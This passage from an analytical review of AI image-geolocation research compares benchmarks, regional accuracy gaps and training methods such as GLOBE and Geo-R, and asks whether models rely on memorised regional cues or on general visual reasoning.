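The wording of the request can have a similar effect. When Xue and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short prompt that asked only for the location, it named the right country for 32.7 per cent of single views. With a long, structured prompt, it did so for 84.2 per cent. At least part of the improvement was in the form of the replies. Even with the short prompt, GPT-4o placed 38.7 per cent of the pictures within 25 km, and a point that close is almost always in the right country, so it must have lost credit for some countries that it had in effect located. The scoring software rejects replies that have missing fields or give "unknown" as an answer, and the long prompt lists the required fields and forbids that answer. The result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with Goedecke's finding that a long prompt did not help o3.

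### How researchers built the main sets

Im2GPS3k dates from 2017 and is still the usual benchmark for measuring progress. *SpotAgent* (2026) lists a method from that year that compared each photo with a database of others and placed 19.4 per cent within 25 km of their true locations. Jiang and colleagues report 56.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. Some of that gain may come from models having seen the photos in training, since the set has been public for so long. Similar pictures are also easy to find online. In *GeoSearch* (2026), adding a web search for matching images raised the score of an existing program, GeoRanker, from 36.5 to 55.1 per cent.

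To reduce this risk, Li and colleagues assembled three new sets for IMAGEO-Bench. The largest has 6,152 street scenes from 123 countries, taken from a collection of about 10 million images on the street-photo services Mapillary and KartaView. The researchers started with a part of the collection that people had already labelled by hand, kept the clear images, and then removed only 26 for having no signs or other obvious cues. Just over half the scenes are in Europe and 2.4 per cent are in Africa. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled about 70 per cent of the scenes as urban.

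IMAGEO-Bench's second set has 2,929 pictures that visitors uploaded to Google Maps, showing restaurants, hotels, parks and other places of interest in the United States. Many show a building or an interior rather than a street. The third set has 220 private photos that the researchers collected themselves, none of them from a public source.

GeoRC, by Talreja and colleagues, has 500 scenes from popular GeoGuessr maps. The makers of these maps choose random coordinates and take the nearest Street View image, so players often land on an ordinary stretch of road, but only where Google's cars have been. One of the maps is limited to cities. Three experts wrote the benchmark's 800 explanations. All three explained the same 150 scenes, and they divided the other 350 among themselves.

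GeoRC measures accuracy by country alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91.2 per cent right and GPT-5 got 88.4, while the experts scored 90.0, 96.7 and 97.3. The comparison slightly favours the experts, who sometimes worked out the hemisphere from the game's compass, which the models didn't have.

*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents EarthWhere, a benchmark with two parts. The first has 500 multiple-choice questions about which country a 360-degree panorama shows. The wrong options are neighbouring countries or, where there are too few of those, culturally related ones. Qian and colleagues started with 8,041 images from an online geography game. They used open-weight models to filter out images with national flags, distinctive writing on shops and advertisements, or too little information. Of the 680 that remained, they kept the 500 with the highest scores from human players.

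Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 68.4 per cent of these questions correctly without web search, more than any other model. With four options, guessing would get 25 per cent. If a model knows a share p of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores p + (1 − p) / 4, so 68.4 per cent corresponds to knowing about 58 per cent of the answers. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.5V, scored 43.8 per cent. The other open-weight models averaged 19.6 per cent, which Qian and colleagues describe as around chance but is below it, so these models may have given some replies that did not count.

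EarthWhere's second part has 310 street-level puzzles from online videos in which someone explains how they found a place. Some require coordinates and others a place name. For names, the model earns credit for each correct level, from the largest down, until its first mistake. If the puzzle gives the country, five levels remain, from province to street. A model that gets the province and city right but the county wrong scores 2 out of 5.

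Gemini 2.5 Pro, again without web search, located 58.1 per cent of the coordinate puzzles from YouTube to within a kilometre, but only 2.1 per cent (one picture out of 47) of those from the Chinese site Bilibili. It located 86.0 per cent of the YouTube puzzles and 53.2 per cent of the Bilibili ones to within 200 km. Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to the regions that the two sites cover, but the video makers on each site may also have chosen puzzles of different difficulty.

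The overall EarthWhere score combines country accuracy, credit for place names and accuracy within a kilometre. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 56.3 per cent. Since 500 of the 810 items are country questions, a model can rank highly overall without being good at finding streets.

Almost every recent benchmark includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is the easiest model to compare across them.

| Pictures | Number | Right country | Right city | Median error |
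|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGEO-Bench, street scenes | 6,152 | 92.4% | 44.1% | 4.2 km |
| IMAGEO-Bench, US places | 2,929 | – | 26.4% | 150.4 km |
| IMAGEO-Bench, private photos | 220 | 97.0% | 58.7% | 0.7 km |
| GeoRC | 500 | 91.2% | – | – |
| ERGeoBench, single views | 2,207 | 94.3% | 48.9% | 8.1 km |
| EarthWhere, country questions | 500 | 68.4% | – | – |

The newest results come from Mao and colleagues, who included 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championship. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the models, averaging 4,352 points, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. The finalists had one minute and a map to click on, whereas the models had up to 40 steps but no map. The rounds were publicly broadcast and could have been in the models' training data, but this is unlikely to have helped much, because 19 of the 23 models scored higher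 on the 80 locations never used in a public competition.

### How the choice of pictures changes the test

The same model scores 92.4 per cent on IMAGEO-Bench's street scenes and 68.4 per cent on EarthWhere's country questions. With 500 questions, chance could shift the lower figure by about four points, which is too little to explain the gap. The difficult wrong options cannot explain it by themselves either, because choosing from four countries should be easier than choosing from every country, including those same neighbours. The panoramas are not an obvious handicap, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on ERGeoBench with a full panorama (96.3 per cent) than with a single view.

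An urban street scene usually contains shopfronts and road signs, and a model that reads them can often identify the country from the language alone. EarthWhere's filter removes much of this evidence. The remaining clues include the difference between a Czech bollard and a German one, or a subtler difference in the overall look of the two countries. Climate and the position of the sun do little to distinguish neighbouring countries. EarthWhere's country questions therefore test finer cues better than IMAGEO-Bench's street scenes, which give a model more text to read.

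The two sets also cover different countries. The United States, Germany, Japan and France make up 38 per cent of IMAGEO-Bench's street scenes, and models tend to do well in countries that people photograph a lot. The comparison cannot show how much of the 24-point gap comes from the missing text and how much from the mix of countries. Separating the two requires hiding the text in a picture and leaving the rest unchanged, as some researchers have done.

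The pictures of American places are also hard to locate because cues that identify a country, such as the language on signs, the side of the road people drive on and the colour of the centre lines, are much the same in every state. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right state for only 49.5 per cent of these pictures. Many of the pictures also show interiors, which contain fewer regional cues.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's median error on the private photos was 0.7 km, lower than on either public set. This accuracy cannot come from memorising the test photos, because they were never public, but the model could have seen many other pictures of the same places. The private photos may also have been easier, as most show cities and suburbs.

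The way ERGeoBench samples locations makes its median error less useful for comparing models. Xue and colleagues chose locations within 5 km of the centres of the world's 1,000 most populous cities and favoured central streets, so a model that recognises the city can answer with its centre and be only a few kilometres off. GPT-4o and the three Gemini models tested differ little in median error (7.0 to 8.1 km) but more in accuracy within a kilometre (5.0 to 15.0 per cent). The researchers also tested models on 20 wilderness scenes, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on their combined scale of 0 to 100 fell from 69.0 to 47.8. Twenty scenes are too few for a precise estimate, but all three models in that test dropped by more than 20 points.

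A different set of pictures can reverse the order of two models. Jiang and colleagues built PAVED from 2,524 street-level images of places where users of the app Foursquare had checked in. They selected pictures with clear cues, such as shopping streets and residential districts. GPT-5.5 placed 39.4 per cent of them within 25 km of the true location, and Gemini 3 Flash placed 54.7 per cent. On Im2GPS3k, GPT-5.5 was ahead, with 56.5 against 51.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 may have been trained on more of Im2GPS3k's old Flickr photos, or it may be better at the kind of picture people post on Flickr, but the scores alone do not show which.

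Many benchmarks keep only pictures that people have located. *GeoExplain* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with 6,085 locations from GeoGuessr's daily challenges and kept 5,459. It discarded places near famous landmarks and places for which no player had posted a convincing explanation. An explanation qualified only if its writer had scored at least 4,000 points, which requires a guess within about 333 km. EarthWhere's puzzles come from videos with a worked solution, so they are also biased towards places that people can locate.

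Choosing pictures that contain location cues makes sense, because a picture of a bare wall can't test geolocation. But it favours pictures whose cues people can put into words. If a model can recognise a region from the colour of the grass and sky, without any cue a human player would mention, these benchmarks will contain few of the pictures where that ability matters most.

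## The case for memorised regional cues

If memorised regional cues explain the models' accuracy, a model locates a photograph much as a trained GeoGuessr player does, by detecting a feature and recalling the regions that have it. The first argument for this view is that players have to memorise a great deal to become good at the game.

### How players learn

taz's *Geoguessr-Weltmeisterschaft in Berlin*, a German newspaper report on the 2026 world championship, describes what the 24 contestants had learned by heart. They can read scripts from Cyrillic to Japanese kanji, and they know Brazil's dialling codes and Indonesia's administrative districts. Radu Casapu, the defending champion, went out in the round of 16. The location that annoyed him most was in India, where he had overlooked a sign in Hindi that would have helped him find the right area. Everyone who plays at this level can read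 Hindi, he said. Some fans had brought a 3D-printed model of a rubbish bin that exists only in Newfoundland.

Players call such facts metas, and several websites teach them. MetaSpotter's *Learn GeoGuessr metas with spaced repetition* advertises 14,516 clues on flashcards, each repeated shortly before the learner is likely to forget it. The site calls regional designs of poles, lines and plates "few and concrete", so a player can learn them one by one. One card explains that Austrian and Slovenian bollards look almost identical, but the Slovenian ones always have a white reflector on the back and the Austrian ones rarely do.

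Learnable Meta, a set of practice maps, began when a player tried to teach clues to friends during ordinary games. The friends forgot each clue before it appeared again, so the maps display a note about the location after each guess. Trevor Rainbolt, a professional player quoted in Laughing Squid's *Professional GeoGuessr Explains How He Identifies International Locations While Playing*, points out that Google blurs all number plates, so players have to learn what the blurred plates look like.

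Some of the most useful facts are about Google's coverage, and knowing about climate or architecture doesn't help with these. Sam Patterson, the player who lost to o3, explains on Willison's blog that players sort Street View images into generations. The second has low resolution, the third is sharper but has a distinctive blur around the car, and the fourth has the best quality. Each country tends to have only one or two generations. In the images, another car follows Google's in Nigeria and Tunisia, smoke from forest fires fills parts of Russia, and thick fog covers one road in Turkey. taz adds that Google's car has a long antenna in Russia and a snorkel in Kenya.

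Memorised facts were not enough even at the championship. In the deciding game, the finalists saw a country road somewhere in eastern Europe. The Hungarian player Debre could not tell whether it was in the north or the south, so he guessed Belarus, in the middle, although Belarus has no Street View coverage. The road was in north-western Russia, and his guess was closer than his opponent's in Ukraine. The last picture showed only an unpaved road, dry open country, some bushes and mountains. Debre chose northern Namibia within seconds and won the title. To choose Belarus, he had to reason about his own uncertainty, and his Namibia guess looks more like recognising a landscape by its appearance than recalling a flashcard.

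### The cues that models cite

Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, attribute the models' ability mainly to "rich world knowledge acquired through large-scale multimodal pretraining", along with the use of tools such as online maps. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of images and text. They describe how Gemini 2.5 Pro located a picture from Jakarta. It inferred Indonesia or Malaysia from the words "khusus inap" and "keluar" on signs, then identified Gambir station from the name Gambir, the initials of the Indonesian railway company and the national monument in the distance. At each step, the model matched something visible to a stored fact. Li and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same model cited a number plate beginning with B, the code for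 the Jakarta area.

Zhang and Cheng collected Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations for panoramas from the world's most populous cities to find out which cues it uses most. Another language model sorted the cues into 16 types. Gemini cited building style in 97 per cent of cases and vehicles least often. Its average error was lowest for pictures where it cited a station, airport or bus stop, and second lowest where it cited language or text.

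The 97 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly every city picture contains buildings. A cue that appears in almost every explanation, whether the guess is right or wrong, cannot explain why some guesses are better than others. "Building style" is also broad. It could mean a specific rule about window frames, which would be cue knowledge, or a general impression of the street, which would be closer to appearance recognition. The figures for stations and text are more informative, but they mostly reflect landmarks and place names rather than bollards and road lines.

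Li and colleagues made word clouds, which show more frequent words in larger type, from the models' explanations on IMAGEO-Bench, but they give no counts. The largest words for o3 include "sign", "street", "road", "lane" and "traffic light", followed by the names of colours. They link the colours to traffic rules, such as those for centre lines. They conclude that "models rely on visual anchors, not holistic understanding", and that o3 depends heavily on text and regulated road features and makes too little use of vegetation, climate and terrain.

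Some of these words probably came from the prompt, which asked every model to comment on text and signage, suggested "street signs, business names, license plates" as examples, and included a sample answer that mentioned New York plates. Word clouds also count a word when a model says the thing is absent. For a wooded path in Luxembourg, o3 wrote that there was no readable text or signage, and this still added to the count for "signage". But the prompt does not fully explain the word choices, because Claude 3.5 Haiku received the same instructions and wrote more about architecture and trees.

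The verdict about visual anchors also draws on a statistical model of when a guess names the right city:

P(right city) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)))

Each x is 1 if the picture has a given label, such as "urban", and 0 if it does not. A positive weight w means the label is associated with better guesses, and b sets the starting level. For nearly all models, the weights were positive for urban scenes, outdoor scenes and landmarks, and negative for rural, natural and indoor scenes. This is consistent with models relying on signs and road furniture, which are more common in cities. But people also photograph cities more often, so a model that recognised the overall look of places would show the same pattern.

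The labels came from the tested models themselves and are not very reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a landmark in 99.67 per cent of the pictures, while the other models did so in 41.77 per cent. In a second analysis, the same kinds of label explained at most 17 per cent of the variation in distance error on street scenes. Neither analysis included a variable for the layout of the scene, so they are weak evidence that models do not use a holistic impression.

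A model may also cite cues that had no influence on its guess, as Hays argued about invented details. Qian and colleagues tested this on EarthWhere's street-level puzzles, for which people had checked a list of useful clues. Another model scored each explanation on which of these clues it used, giving more weight to clues that narrowed down the location more. If explanations reflected the real basis of the guesses, this score should rise with the quality of the answers. The correlation was only 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro without web search, and the highest for any model was 0.39. Errors by the judge would lower these figures, and GPT-5 gave only summaries of its reasoning, but the correlation was weak even for models that showed more of their reasoning.

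In one IMAGEO-Bench example, o3's explanation correctly matched the clock tower and statue in a picture to Philadelphia's City Hall. However, o3 did not use this identification in its final answer, which was Honolulu, with a confidence of 4 out of 5. It justified that answer by saying the picture contained Chinese text and palm trees.

### Regional gaps in accuracy

Models' accuracy in different regions is better evidence than their explanations, because it does not depend on what they write about themselves. Estimating latitude from a shadow works the same way in Sichuan as in Spain, but knowledge of regional cues should be better for regions that appear often in the training data. If models do much better on one of two equally informative sets of pictures, they probably know more about the region it covers.

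The largest reported gap is between EarthWhere's YouTube puzzles, which are mostly European and American, and its Bilibili puzzles, which are mostly Chinese. Qian and colleagues describe the YouTube scores as 42.7 per cent higher in one passage and 47.0 per cent higher in another, but both figures are differences in percentage points on the puzzles that ask for a place name. The smaller figure covers ten models without web search, while the larger also includes runs with it. The smaller is the better measure here because a model that searches the web can look up what it does not know. The average YouTube score was more than three times the Bilibili score.

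| Average of ten models, no web search | YouTube | Bilibili |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for place names | 61.2% | 18.5% |
| Coordinates within 1 km | 37.9% | 1.7% |
| Coordinates within 200 km | 74.2% | 50.0% |

Only about 26 of the YouTube puzzles ask for a place name, but even so small a sample is unlikely to produce a gap of 43 points by chance. The bigger problem is that the Bilibili puzzles may be harder, and the coordinate puzzles give some support to this. The models placed half of the Bilibili pictures within 200 km but almost none within a kilometre, so most of the difficulty was in finding the exact spot rather than the general area. Regional cues such as pole designs help more with finding the general area.

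Comparing models on the same puzzles removes the difference in difficulty. Nine of the ten models placed a larger share of YouTube than Bilibili pictures within 200 km, by margins ranging from 19 points for GLM-4.5V to 35. The exception was Skywork-R1V3, which scored 43.8 per cent on YouTube and 53.2 per cent on Bilibili. It equalled Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Bilibili pictures but was 42 points behind it on the YouTube pictures. Skywork and GLM come from Chinese developers, whose training data may include more pictures of China. The pattern fits the cue-knowledge explanation, but the test had only 47 Bilibili pictures, and all ten models scored between 44 and 56 per cent on them. Skywork's result may therefore reflect its weakness on the YouTube pictures more than any special knowledge of China.

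IMAGEO-Bench shows similar differences between countries. Li and colleagues calculated accuracy for every country with more than 20 street scenes. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost always right in North America, Russia and Australia, and all the models did well in the United States, Australia and western Europe. Within the United States, the stronger models did best in California, Hawaii and Florida. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to richer training data and clearer visual cues, but their figures do not separate these two explanations.

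The accuracy measure may exaggerate the gaps between countries because it counts only how many of each country's pictures a model identifies correctly. A model that answers "United States" whenever it is unsure will identify most American pictures but mislabel pictures from other countries. It would appear to be good at recognising American places, although it had only learned that "United States" is a common answer. Checking how often its "United States" answers are correct would reveal this.

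The data that researchers can inspect is uneven. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that 15 countries accounted for 77.2 per cent of the captions that indicated a location in Re-LAION2B-en, a large public collection of pictures with English captions. Mapillary, which supplied many of IMAGEO-Bench's scenes, has dense coverage in western Europe and North America, and *GeoContext* (2026) identifies mainland China as its largest gap. Developers seldom publish what they train their commercial models on, so the link between these imbalances and the models' errors is plausible but unproven.

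A further test suggests that the gaps involve more than roadside cues. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on Google Landmarks V2, a collection of landmark photos. All of the models had smaller errors in Europe than elsewhere. To locate a famous church, a model has to recognise it, and familiarity with the country's bollards helps little. The training data could therefore produce regional gaps through knowledge of individual landmarks, familiarity with the look of a region, or knowledge of roadside cues.

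### A test within South Korea

In a test confined to one country, models cannot score well just by recognising the language. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, built such a test, KoreaGEO, from 1,080 Street View images of South Korea. A quarter are from Seoul, another quarter from the densely populated cities around it, and the rest from other large cities, smaller towns and rural counties. Ten models had to give an address and coordinates for each image.

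Many wrong answers were Seoul. Wang and colleagues measured how concentrated each model's guesses were with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all guesses that name city i. If a model divides its guesses equally among N cities, H is log₂ N, so 2ᴴ can be read as an effective number of cities. The last column of the table gives this number for four of the models.

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 20 km | Within 100 km | Effective number of cities |
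|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% | 42.2% | 66.9% | 33 |
| o3 | 9.9% | 38.2% | 63.5% | 27 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 3.8% | 37.7% | 59.6% | 5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.8% | 28.8% | 61.4% | 4 |

A program that always answered "central Seoul" would place about a quarter of the pictures within 20 km, so Qwen's 28.8 per cent is hardly better than having no local knowledge. The program would score higher at 100 km because that radius takes in the surrounding cities, which helps to explain why the models differ so little in that column. In terms of the formula for combining cues, these models recognise Korea and then rely on the prior, as one would expect of a model that lacks the likelihoods for individual Korean cities.

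Wang and colleagues also gave the models captions that revealed the location or somewhere near it. The share of o3's guesses within 20 km rose from 38.2 to 96.5 per cent, and HyperCLOVA X's rose from 37.7 to 75.2 per cent. The models could therefore locate most of these places when given a name, but often failed to do so from the look of a street alone. They may have lacked knowledge of regional cues or failed to recognise the places' appearance, but the image encoder may also have lost the details that distinguish one Korean city from another.

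HyperCLOVA X comes from the Korean company NAVER, but it only matched GPT-4o within 20 km and did half as well within a kilometre. This is a problem for the simplest version of the argument, in which a Korean company's model should be best at recognising Korea. However, the developer's nationality is weak evidence of how many Korean street pictures were in the training data, and a model can be trained on a great deal of Korean text without learning what Korean towns look like.

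Other differences within KoreaGEO are harder to interpret. Averaged over the ten models, 37.4 per cent of guesses for urban scenes were within 20 km, against 13.6 per cent for rural ones. Guesses were also more accurate for pictures with foreign text, mostly in Latin letters (42.0 per cent), than for those with Korean text (34.4 per cent). Wang and colleagues suspect that the models process Korean script less well. The models' tendency to answer Seoul could produce both results, since Seoul has no rural counties and foreign signs may be more common there than in small towns.

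Accuracy probably depends on knowledge acquired in training, because a method that worked equally well everywhere would not produce such regional gaps unless the pictures themselves differed a great deal. The gaps do not show that this knowledge is enough. Qian and colleagues gave four models one, two or three of EarthWhere's human-checked clues as text, and scores generally rose, although GPT-4o's fell. The researchers had reduced the clues to visible features, such as a type of pole, without saying which region they indicated. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from pointing out features that the models had already learned to associate with particular regions.

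### What the explanation predicts

If cue knowledge limits accuracy, longer reasoning should help only a little. A model that never learned which country puts a white reflector on the back of its bollards will not work it out by reasoning longer. Extra steps could still help a model retrieve a half-remembered fact or notice that two cues conflict. Any improvement should therefore be largest in regions the model already knows well, and should not close the gap between the European and the Chinese puzzles.

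The higher a cue's likelihood ratio, the more accuracy should fall when the cue is removed from a picture. Suppose that a bollard is 20 times as likely in Austria as in Slovenia and that everything else in the picture fits both equally well. With the bollard visible, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of Austria, and a good guesser is about 95 per cent sure. Without it, the two countries are equally likely. Hiding an equally large patch of grass should make almost no difference, and replacing the bollard with a Slovenian one should change the guess to Slovenia.

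If a model relies on memorised regional cues, it should be possible to make it unlearn the cues for one region without much damage to its other skills, or even to its knowledge of other regions. A model that had lost its knowledge of Austrian bollards would still recognise Brazilian utility poles. Adding a written rule about Austrian bollards to the prompt should restore the lost accuracy. If the model had lost all its knowledge of Austrian cues and still placed the picture in Austria without the rule, its accuracy must have come from something else.

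## The case for general visual reasoning

Several research groups have built geolocation systems in the belief that models already know enough about the world and mainly need to reason better about what they see. Older programs matched a photo to a square on a map grid or to the most similar picture in a database. *Thinking with Map* (2026) presents an agent that consults online maps. It objects that the older programs treat the whole image as a single feature instead of separating its clues, and it calls geolocation for vision-language models "a natural testbed for vision, understanding and reasoning".

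If this view is right, a modest amount of training in how to use cues should make a model much more accurate, even if the training covers too few places to teach the cues themselves. Better instructions alone might also help.

### GLOBE and its rewards

In *Recognition through Reasoning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a system called GLOBE from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Alibaba's open-weight model with about 7 billion weights. They started with MP-16, a public collection of over four million Flickr photos with known locations. Two models about ten times the size of Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified each photo as locatable or not, generated reasoning and predicted a place. The researchers discarded photos that the models classified as unlocatable or placed incorrectly, and photos for which the two models' outputs differed. They also checked that the objects mentioned in the reasoning were in the photo.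 This left 33,000 photos for training and 12,000 for testing.

One training example shows a stadium with "Ohio State" and "Michigan" on the scoreboard. The written reasoning is that this is a college football game, and that the city is Columbus, Ohio, because of the name Ohio State. But the two universities take turns hosting this game, so the names alone leave two possible cities. The crowd's red clothing, Ohio State's colour, suggests that Ohio State was at home, but it is mentioned only as a sign of team spirit. The filters tested the answer and the objects, so they let through reasoning with a missing step.

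GLOBE learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score r combines three rewards:

r = λ₁R_loc + λ₂R_vis + λ₃R_geo

R_loc is the estimated probability that the photo can be located. R_vis is the share of things named in the model's reasoning that match something in the picture or in the reference reasoning. R_geo is 0 for the wrong country, 1 − α for the right country but the wrong city, and 1 if both are right. The researchers choose the weights (the λs and α).

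The training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 for mathematical problems. The model writes k different answers for the same photo, and a program compares each score with the group's average:

Aⱼ = rⱼ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k

Suppose that only R_geo counts, α is 0.5, and the photo shows Lisbon. The answers Lisbon, Porto, Seville and Rio de Janeiro score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, averaging 0.375. The advantage A is then +0.625 for Lisbon, +0.125 for Porto and −0.375 for each of the others. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. It gives every part of the Lisbon answer the same credit, so under this reward a correct guess with a poor argument counts as much as one with a good argument.

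The update maximises the average of

min(ρⱼAⱼ, clip(ρⱼ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aⱼ) − β D_KL

where ρⱼ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The clipping limits how much one update can change that probability. D_KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Right city | Right country |
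|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 78.3% |
| Imitating worked examples | 46.4% | 84.9% |
| R_vis only | 48.8% | 83.7% |
| R_geo only | 50.3% | 87.3% |
| R_vis and R_geo | 50.5% | 87.2% |
| All three rewards | 53.2% | 88.5% |

With all three rewards, GLOBE's city-level accuracy on the test photos was 16 percentage points higher than that of the same model without this training. It also beat Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the larger version of its base model, which scored 44.5 per cent. A model with ten times as many weights can store far more facts, so GLOBE's higher score favours reasoning over cue knowledge. The small training set also favours reasoning, because 33,000 photos spread evenly over the world's countries would be about 170 per country, which is not many for learning bollards, poles and plates.

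The most striking result is that R_vis alone raised city accuracy by almost 12 points. This reward depends on whether the model mentions things that are really in the photo, not on whether it gets the location right. The reference reasoning may contain some place names, but the objects listed for the stadium photo are just "stadium", "scoreboard" and "seating". Rewarding a model for naming a scoreboard can't teach it where Columbus is, so the model must already have contained that information and failed to use it.

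According to the published formulas, R_loc should make no difference. It depends only on the photo, so it is the same for all k answers and subtracting the average cancels it. Yet adding it to the other two rewards raised city accuracy by 2.7 points. Either the software calculated R_loc differently, or two training runs can differ by that much by chance. If the difference was chance, the gaps between most of the trained versions mean little, although the gap between trained and untrained versions remains.

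### Geo-R and the order of the steps

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization*, wanted to avoid using reasoning written by other models, which can contain invented details. For their system, Geo-R, they looked up each training photo's coordinates in databases of administrative boundaries and listed the country, province and city, in that order. This list, which they call a Chain of Region, contains no visual cues, so the model has to find the evidence for each step itself.

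Before any training, they tested the idea by giving the same models a plain request for coordinates, a request to think step by step, or a request to narrow down from country to city first. The table gives the share of Im2GPS3k photos that the 7B model placed within each distance, with the fully trained Geo-R in the last row.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 km | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5.3% | 24.3% | 61.4% |
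| Think step by step | 6.3% | 26.1% | 60.6% |
| Country, province, city | 7.1% | 33.7% | 73.4% |
| Fully trained as Geo-R | 18.1% | 41.5% | 75.3% |

An instruction adds no geographic facts, so the extra 12 percentage points at 750 km must come from better use of what the model already stored. Because the weights are identical in the first three rows, this is cleaner evidence for the reasoning view than any result from a trained model. The 32B model benefited less. Its accuracy within 25 km rose from 29.7 to 35.0 per cent, and ordinary step-by-step thinking already achieved most of that gain. Within 750 km, it did slightly worse with the new instruction. Larger models may follow a sensible order without being told to, as o3 may have done in Goedecke's test of Piper's prompt.

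Geo-R's training then has two stages. In the first, the model imitates 500,000 region chains with coordinates. In the second, it learns by GRPO from 200,000 photos, with a reward that depends on the distance d in kilometres:

- up to 750 km: 1 − 0.5 × d / 750
- from 750 to 2,500 km: 0.5 − 0.3 × (d − 750) / 1,750
- beyond 2,500 km: 0.2 − 0.2 × (d − 2,500) / 17,500

An answer without exactly one valid pair of coordinates scores zero. The reward falls only slightly over short distances, from 0.999 for a guess 1 km off to 0.983 for one 25 km off, so the model gains little by finding the exact spot.

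When all k answers to a photo score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that photo. This often happens with famous places, where every guess is right. Wu and colleagues therefore built a set of harder photos. They found 100,000 photos that a small 3B model located correctly and excluded every photo taken within 200 km of any of them. The remaining photos were mostly from remote places.

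They ran their training comparisons on the 3B model. The next table again gives results on Im2GPS3k.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1 km | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the country-to-city instruction | 4.5% | 24.1% | 56.7% |
| 10,000 random photos, locations only | 5.8% | 25.6% | 67.7% |
| 10,000 random photos, region chains | 7.3% | 28.1% | 69.0% |
| 10,000 remote photos, region chains | 4.9% | 27.1% | 67.4% |
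| 500,000 random photos, locations only | 10.4% | 30.9% | 70.5% |
| 500,000 random photos, region chains | 12.6% | 31.7% | 70.3% |
| The same, then GRPO on 200,000 remote photos | 14.8% | 36.3% | 72.7% |

Training on region chains beats training on locations alone by at most 2.5 points in this table, and at 750 km with 500,000 photos it makes no difference. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on photos paired with their locations, which weakens the claim that the model learned structured reasoning.

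The results from training on remote photos give more support to the reasoning view. The photos in Im2GPS3k are probably mostly from places that many people visit, and the remote set excludes the surroundings of such places. Training on the remote set still produced most of the improvement at 750 km, 10.7 points compared with 12.3 for random photos. The model can't have gained this by memorising the cues of the places in the test, because the remote set contains hardly any photos of them. At 1 km, remote photos added only 0.4 points, compared with 2.8 for random photos. Finding an exact spot seems to require training on photos of the area, while something more general seems to improve guesses about the country.

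Whatever that general skill is, the model learned most of it from 10,000 photos. Another 490,000 raised accuracy within 750 km by less than 3 points but nearly doubled accuracy within 1 km when the training used locations alone. One would expect this pattern if the model quickly learned how to approach the task and then slowly learned about particular places.

GRPO clearly improved accuracy only in the run with 200,000 remote photos, which gained 4.6 points at 25 km. After the model was trained to imitate 10,000 chains, GRPO on 10,000 random photos lowered accuracy at 25 km from 28.1 to 24.3 per cent. After 500,000 chains, GRPO on 10,000 photos did not help, whether the photos were random or remote. One might expect a method that only sharpened reasoning to need fewer examples, but the small runs may have failed for technical reasons.

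### Learning to reason or learning to answer

The general skill may be something less impressive than reasoning. Three groups tested the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Im2GPS3k. It placed 32.5 per cent of the photos within 25 km in the GLOBE tests, 24.3 per cent in the Geo-R tests, and 16.6 per cent in the *GRE Suite* tests (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The GLOBE group asked the model for a city and used software to convert it to coordinates, while the other two groups asked the model for coordinates. After training, the three systems scored 40.2, 41.5 and 35.3 per cent. These scores differ much less than the untrained model's did, so part of each reported gain reflects how badly the untrained model handled that group's request.

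On a second test set of Street View images, Wang, Pan and colleagues found that the untrained model placed only 8.7 per cent of the images within 2,500 km of the correct location. A program that always answered with the middle of Europe would probably do better, so the model must often have given no usable coordinates. Training that fixes this raises the score at every distance without improving the model's reasoning or knowledge. The improvement would also carry over from remote places to popular ones, as the gains at 750 km did in the Geo-R tests.

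The GRE system includes a direct attempt to train reasoning separately. The model was first trained to imitate 20,000 explanations written by o3. It was then given photos, each with a chain of reasoning and an answer, and trained to classify the answer as right or wrong. This resembles a general step in visual reasoning, checking a guess against the picture. A further stage used GRPO to train the model to give coordinates itself.

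After imitation training alone, the model placed 29.3 per cent of Im2GPS3k images within 25 km. Adding the judging stage lowered this to 28.1 per cent, adding the coordinate stage raised it to 36.1 per cent, and adding both raised it to 35.3 per cent. When added to the coordinate stage, the judging stage raised the score at 750 km by 2 points, but it lowered the score on the Street View images by nearly one point. Wang, Pan and colleagues attribute the judging stage's weak results to a mismatch between judging answers and producing them. The result still counts against the idea that these models most need better checking.

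### GeoReasoner and the trouble with reasoning data

*GeoReasoner* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper led by GLOBE's first author, tried to separate reasoning from location knowledge. It trained an older model, Qwen-VL, in two stages. For "reasoning tuning", the researchers used about 3,000 clues that players of GeoGuessr and the Chinese game Tuxun had collected, each paired with a Street View image. The model had to name the country and give the reason. For "location tuning", it learned the cities and countries of more than 70,000 Street View images, without explanations. The researchers then tested each stage alone.

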